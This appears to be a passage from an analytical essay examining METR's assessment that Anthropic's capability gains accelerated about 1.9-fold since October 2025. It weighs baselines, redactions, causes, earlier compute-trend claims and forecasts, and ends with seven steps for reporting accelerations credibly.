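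The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It therefore also leaves out uncertainty about the date of the break, which is usually hard to estimate from a short series. METR's other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate changed with the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

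That assumption matters because the index estimates test difficulty and model capability together. Few of Anthropic's benchmarks are still hard for its newest models, so the scores provide little information about the top of the scale, and the index depends heavily on the assumption there. If a different assumption stretches the scale by 50% only above October 2025's best score, the later rate and the ratio both rise by 50%.

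When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A third possibility is that the baseline for all developers includes the months after September 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models had already sped up progress across the field. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lists a slow historical rate at Anthropic and overfitting to benchmarks among the ways its estimate could be too high.

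Some reports inadvertently changed the baseline. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, in November 2025. The faster trend in METR's fit had already started by then, so that fit gives the same pace for November 2025 and November 2026. Cotra compares the year since October 2025 with the twelve months before it, a baseline that starts seven months later than METR's.

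#### METR's overall judgement

METR used other evidence besides the AECI. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the baseline pace, though a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR is uncertain how far the finding applies to other work.

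Much of the other evidence is unpublished. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

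The redactions weaken the case for outsiders. They can check the reasoning behind the 1.9, but most cannot check why METR settled on 2 when its own analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to Brinsa, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

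### A jump followed by a smaller change of slope

METR's main fit has a change of slope and no jump. A single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with an unchanged rate fits only the public models. The unreleased models also raised the estimate. Mowshowitz traces the estimate from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, and then to 1.9.

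A trend with both a jump and a change of slope can still be fitted to the data. In dprkay's fit, the rate after the jump is 1.63 times the old one. Models take time to train, and researchers take time to learn how to use a new one, so dprkay also tried starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. Both refits use only data that METR had, and they differ from METR's line only in treating part of the gain as a one-time jump.

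The two descriptions agree about the past year but not the next, for which the refit implies a rate of 24 to 25 points a year and METR's line implies 29. If Anthropic produced seven evenly spaced frontier models over that year, and each score had the standard error of 1.7 points that Anthropic's intervals implied in June, the standard error of the new rate would be about 1.9 points a year. A year of new data might therefore not be enough to detect a gap of four or five points.

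The newest score doesn't distinguish between them either. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), Kaplan's article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, has 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is about three months of progress at either of the faster rates, and five and a half months at the old one. A commenter extended the pace from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and described the new score as on trend.

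dprkay's own conclusion is a compromise, in which Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about twice that rate only recently. If so, METR's average is close to the truth for October, but for the wrong reason, since it includes a jump and a slower period that partly cancel out.

The refits also matter for the policy, because the ratio is near 2 if the Mythos jump counts as part of the recent pace and about 1.6 or 1.7 if it doesn't. In Cotra's summary, "sustained" describes the baseline but not the recent rate. It seems fairer to treat the two periods alike, so if one-off jumps are excluded from the sustained rate before AI contributed, they should be excluded afterwards too.

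### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. In its August 2026 report, it said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This seems to contradict METR's assessment three months later, but the two differ partly because they use different baselines.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The baseline there is the pace researchers would have today without AI tools, while the baseline for METR's 1.9 figure is the pace in a past period. The two baselines differ whenever something other than AI has also sped up the work.

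Suppose a lab's score used to rise by 10 points a year. With better methods and a larger staff, it would now rise by 12 without AI, and with AI it rises by 20. The lab is "twice as fast" as it used to be, but AI has sped up its research by a factor of only 1.67, so "not yet by a factor of 2" is also true.

METR had a more direct objection, because it had read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a good point, because if the estimate is 1.97 with an uncertainty of several tenths, the true value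 is about as likely to be above 2 as below it, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt more precautions before the danger is high, so models can cross it while the risk is still low.

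The disagreement continued one from the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR also criticised the staff survey on which Anthropic had partly relied, citing its sample size, its wording and the treatment of one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The private estimate of just below 2 shows how much that assumption can matter.

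### How much of the change comes from AI

A slope ratio measures how much the pace has changed but gives no information about the cause. The second condition in Anthropic's policy concerns the cause.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

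Taken as a share of the added pace, the 80% converts a historical ratio into the ratio that Anthropic's August statement was about, which compares research with and without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline, the increase is 0.9. AI supplies 0.72 of that, so without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the baseline. AI therefore makes the work 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. Other combinations give:

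| Pace compared with the baseline | If AI explains 60% of the increase | 80% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

METR's two central estimates are therefore consistent with Anthropic's public statement in August. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the baseline before AI alone had doubled the pace.

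#### Computing power and hiring

Labs use more computing power for training every year, and a larger training run usually gives a better model. Compute was also growing during the baseline period, so steady growth is already part of the old rate and can't explain a higher one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration either.

dprkay accepts this for the change of slope, but is less sure about the jump. Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced only nine days later. If better algorithms produced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 should have gained from them too, unless Anthropic trained it with much less compute than the trend would suggest. A company's total compute can grow steadily while it spends an unusual share of it on one model, so ruling out faster growth overall does not rule out a jump from one large training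 run. METR's compute data might answer this, but the details are not public.

Hiring raises a similar issue. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Cotra argues that new ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs a growing staff just to keep its old pace, and only faster growth would raise it. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a speed-up this large by hiring any number of people. Nobody has published the headcount figures that would show whether hiring sped up in 2025.

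One Anthropic researcher told METR that their favoured explanation was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the name of the factor.

#### A method that arrived late

nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, also bears on the baseline. If it is right, Anthropic's rate before October 2025 is the wrong comparison, since it reflects a method that the company was about to replace. The fairer baseline would be the pace of a lab that already had the new method and did not yet get much help from AI. OpenAI's ECI rate of 14 points a year from September 2024 is the nearest available, and Anthropic's recent rate of at least 23 is about 1.6 times that. This is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9.

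Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, remains a problem for this explanation because it came seven months before Anthropic's faster trend began. Grendel1209 pointed out that experiments per researcher at OpenAI levelled off, which is evidence against AI as the main cause. METR's explanation is more convincing for 2026 than for late 2025, but METR's reasons for its confidence are redacted.

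### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some figures are much larger than 2, but they measure other things. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

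| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's estimate of their own speed | The same work without AI |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| 1.97 | A leading indicator in the private Risk Report | An earlier rate |
| 1.9 | Growth of AECI scores | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Cotra shows how a large speed-up of researchers could produce only a doubling of AI progress. The first step is to separate the two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about both the size and the cause of the speed-up.

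The second step separates the two inputs to better algorithms, labour and compute. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

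Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs still more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now have to be about ten times as productive, close to the 12 in the polls. METR gave those polls little weight because staff answered them quickly by reacting with emoji.

The same steps can also be used to estimate overall progress from researchers' output. Based on the eightfold rise in code, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. By Cotra's formula, doubling researchers' output makes discoveries 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A twelvefold gain in output would make overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting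 harder to find. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If compute for experiments is the main limit, even a twelvefold gain in output could have little effect.

The interviews give some support to such a limit. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more ideas. Faster coding helps when writing the code was the slow part, but it helps less when an experiment has to wait for a free training run.

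### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. She uses METR's doubling for the first condition and METR's 80% guess for the second.

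The published figures support the second condition better than the first. The second only requires that AI is a plausible cause, and a majority share meets that on most readings. The first requires twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The AECI ratio is 1.9 even against METR's baseline, which is an average over 19 months, some of them slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, the ratio is about 1.7. But AI may already have been helping during 2025, so the rate without it could have been lower than METR's baseline.

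The words "or expects" give Cotra's reading better support, because Anthropic need not have observed a doubling if it expects one. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A company that measures 1.9 times its old pace, attributes most of the increase to tools that are still improving, and sees nothing about to stop that improvement should probably expect to exceed twice its old pace soon, even on a stricter baseline than METR's.

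## What makes a claim of acceleration credible

Only later scores will show whether Anthropic's faster pace lasts. Some earlier claims and forecasts about the pace of AI are old enough to compare with what happened next.

### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a roughly tenfold increase each year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI chose 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which there was enough information to estimate it.

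Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022.

Errors in the compute estimates can't explain the gap. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two to three, and even a threefold error at both ends of a 300,000-fold rise would only move the doubling time to between 2.9 and 4.1 months. The fits by Sevilla and colleagues show that the time window and the choice of models matter more. In those fits, a model counts as large-scale if it used far more compute than other models of its time.

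| Models | Window | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.4 months | – |
| All | 2012 to 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Without large-scale models | 2012 to 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| All | 2017 to 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| All | 2012 to 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| Without large-scale models | 2012 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 5.0 to 6.8 |

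OpenAI's rate is 3.5 doublings a year. Counting 31 models instead of 15 in the same window lowers the rate to 3.2, and extending the window to cover 2012 to 2022 lowers it further to 2.1. By this calculation, the change of window accounts for about four fifths of the gap and the choice of models for about one fifth.

Leaving out the large-scale models before extending the window changes those shares. The rate for 2012 to 2017 falls to 2.7, so the choice of models explains about 60% of the gap and the window 40%. The two effects overlap because a few huge Go systems make the trend line much steeper at the end of a five-year window but hardly affect it near the middle of a ten-year window.

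Sevilla and colleagues think the main problem with OpenAI's analysis was mixing large-scale and ordinary models. Companies began spending far more on a few flagship projects in late 2015, and a single trend did not predict what came after 2017. But they picked out the large-scale models by eye and set the threshold afterwards, and they are not confident in the distinction.

The ten-year fit also misses a drop in the trend. Compute doubled every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterward, but a single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than either. The later line starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the earlier one ends, partly because the Go systems had pulled up the end of the earlier line. Without the large-scale models, the drop is about fivefold.

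OpenAI's claim was about the largest training runs, and for those the trend broke down quickly. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest run should have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. They cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, so a run 550 times as large would have cost almost $20 billion, before any savings from cheaper chips. Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. OpenAI had also noted that cost would eventually limit the trend.

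The claim that compute growth had sped up around 2012 held up better. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, which makes the later growth rate about seven times the earlier one. Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.6 months after, a ratio of 3.8. Moving the boundary to 2012 lowers the ratio to 3.4. Compute growth did accelerate, but only by about half as much as OpenAI's figures implied.

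### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 gave a number, a range and a date, so later data could contradict it. Each figure implies a doubling time, counting from Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes in November 2025:

| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Place in the forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 20th percentile | 245 days |
| 24 hours | Median | 174 days |
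| 40 hours | 80th percentile | 132 days |

On the same task set, METR's fit to data since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, which would give a time horizon of about 62 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast therefore gave less than a 20% chance that the pace since 2024 would continue.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR's central estimate put it at 12 hours. A horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year would have meant only one doubling in the remaining eleven months, which is slower than any trend METR has fitted. Unless the estimate for Opus 4.6 was far too high, the January median was too low.

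In March Cotra wrote that it was "no longer very plausible" that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Besides time horizons, the evidence included agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system, work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for December was a time horizon of over 100 hours. To reach 100 hours from Opus 4.6's 12, the horizon would have to double about every 108 days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues had found nearly the same pace, 3.6 months per doubling.

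However, their highest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, just above the January median and about a quarter of the March guess. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If METR had kept the same tasks, this result would mean that January's forecast was nearly right and the revision was a mistake.

Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February gives a horizon of about 74 hours by 20 November, when METR published the update, but METR measured 27 hours. If growth did continue at that rate, the new tasks must have shortened horizons by a factor of up to 2.7, or about 1.7 if the best model came out in early September. This is possible, since METR's previous revision of its tasks cut GPT-4 Turbo's horizon by a factor of 2.4. METR may also have overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon. Starting from the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours,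 the same growth rate gives about 32 hours by 20 November, close to the measurement.

Faisal wrote in a news report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast.

The old tasks could not have settled the question either, since METR considered measurements above 16 hours on them unreliable. The forecast's median and upper range were therefore beyond what METR could reliably measure before the year ended. Cotra's March guess came with the condition "if we could measure this", and a colleague suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of how difficult long tasks are. A forecast is easier to check if it names the task set and a substitute measure in case those tasks stop giving reliable results.

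### Todd's indicators of a lasting acceleration

In spring 2026, after Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had appeared within about two months of each other, Todd asked whether this burst was the start of a lasting acceleration. The answer mattered a great deal. Todd estimated that something like AGI, AI that can do most of what people can, was three to four years away if the existing trend continued and one to two if it had sped up. A fluke or an unusually large training run seemed the likeliest cause of the burst. Todd listed five indicators to watch over the next three months:

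- Mythos Preview's time horizon at an 80% success rate
- whether the next one or two big releases were above the ECI trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's or slowed to the same rate
- better estimates of how much AI speeds up AI researchers
- whether the price of computing power kept rising

Todd expected an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview, up from about one hour for Opus 4.6, and called this six months of progress in two. Going from one hour to six is 2.6 doublings, which would take more than ten months at the usual four months per doubling, rather than six, so it is unclear how high a score would have shown acceleration. The indicator also depended on the same model that had raised the question, so a high score could confirm the jump but not show whether later models would keep up the pace.

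The ECI provided clearer evidence, but only after the three months were over. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reached about 162 in June, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. In July, an observer would reasonably have concluded that the burst had ended. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 later in the year was within about two points of the line. By the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the line, or more than four months ahead of the trend. This strengthened the evidence for a faster trend, though that evidence still depended mostly on the newest model.

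Different baselines had also produced opposite readings in the spring. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend, while Anthropic's chart showed about six months of progress in two. A reader of the essay pointed out that both used Anthropic's data. The outside estimates converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared Mythos Preview with the best models from all companies. Anthropic compared it with its own earlier models, which had been behind the best. The baseline also mattered in METR's November assessment, which found a slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers.

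The estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers have changed most. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt thought 1.6 times was more accurate, and Todd calculated that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, too little to explain the jump. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Their estimate undermines Todd's main reason for doubting that AI assistance had caused the acceleration, although outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence.

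METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Random assignment avoids the main weakness of staff surveys, which is that people misjudge their own speed. But this was a pilot with one task whose result is easy to measure. Nobody worked without AI, so it shows only how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6 for this task. The total benefit of using AI could be much larger. A single comparison also can't show whether the gains are growing, but repeating the test with each new model would.

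Neither of the other two indicators could have settled the question. The industry's revenue growth can rise simply because faster-growing companies make up more of the total, so it is hard to interpret without separate figures for each company. Compute prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months, which put them about 46% above the old trend. But strong demand for AI products also raises prices, whether or not research is speeding up. Todd recognised this, and suggested that the rise might be a temporary effect of Anthropic's coding tools.

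### How to report an acceleration

The errors in these cases, and in the earlier examples, suggest seven steps.

1. Fix the window, the rule for choosing a breakpoint and the list of eligible models before new scores arrive. Anyone who chooses them afterwards can make a fast stretch look like a trend without meaning to. OpenAI partly chose its systems because they had used a lot of compute, and Sevilla and colleagues chose their large-scale models by looking at the chart. The rule should also cover what happens if the testers replace their tasks.

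2. Report the rate for every reasonable start and end date. A table with start dates as rows and end dates as columns takes little space and shows at once whether the result depends on one window. In the compute data, the large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months from 2015 to 2017 and every 8.7 months from 2017 to 2022, so a single published rate for them would have been misleading.

3. Give an interval for the slope ratio. Separate intervals for the two rates do not show how uncertain their ratio is. If R is the ratio, and s₁ and s₂ are the relative standard errors of the two rates, a rough 95% interval runs from R ÷ m to R × m, where m = e^(1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)). An analyst can get each s from a published 95% interval by dividing ln(upper ÷ lower) by 3.92. For compute growth after 2010 compared with before, this gives 2.7 to 5.4, so the speed-up is clear. For growth after 2017 compared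 with 2012 to 2017, it gives 0.5 to 1.4, which includes no change at all. If the analyst searched for the breakpoint, the interval should be wider.

4. Compare a jump, a bend and a smooth curve. They can fit past data almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. The compute data show the danger in reverse, since a one-time drop at the end of 2017 makes steady growth look slower. Expanding-window tests can show which curve predicts new data best, but with few models several curves may do about equally well. In that case the analyst should publish all their forecasts.

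5. Refit without the newest model. Sevilla and colleagues found that two Go systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, largely determined whether record-setting compute had slowed after 2015. Without them, growth was about as fast as before. Removing those two models also added to the number of record-setters, because some later models had failed to beat them. If a speed-up disappears without the newest model, analysts should report that and wait for more data. They should not discard the model, because a real acceleration also begins with one surprising score.

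6. Look for a measure with different faults. The ECI and METR's time horizon both depend mainly on tasks that a computer can grade, so they could both be wrong in the same way. Naam reports that OpenAI's time horizon on its own staff's work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. A single round of tests measures ability, not its rate of growth, so Epoch would need to repeat the same tasks with later models to see whether progress on them is speeding up.

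7. Publish a forecast that could fail. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", which almost no later result could contradict. Cotra's forecast was more useful because it could be wrong, and Cotra corrected it within weeks. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, also contains a forecast that later data can check. It put the growth of time horizons at about ten times a year and predicted a probable slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is still about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast has another year to run.

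### Rewriting one claim

"AI progress has doubled in pace" is a common short version of METR's finding about Anthropic. It names no measure, dates or uncertainty, and "AI progress" covers far more than METR measured. A version that the evidence supports would be:

Anthropic's best models have gained points on the company's own capability index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio is 1.4 when all developers are included. Part of the gain may be a one-time jump in April 2026, and the evidence is strongest for tasks with checkable answers.

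A forecast would make the claim easier to test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's best public model should score about 208 a year later at the new rate of 29 points a year, or about 194 at the old rate of 15. A score below about 201, halfway between the two, would suggest that the faster pace had not lasted. Since Anthropic refits the index whenever it adds models and tests, the starting score and the later one would have to come from the same version.
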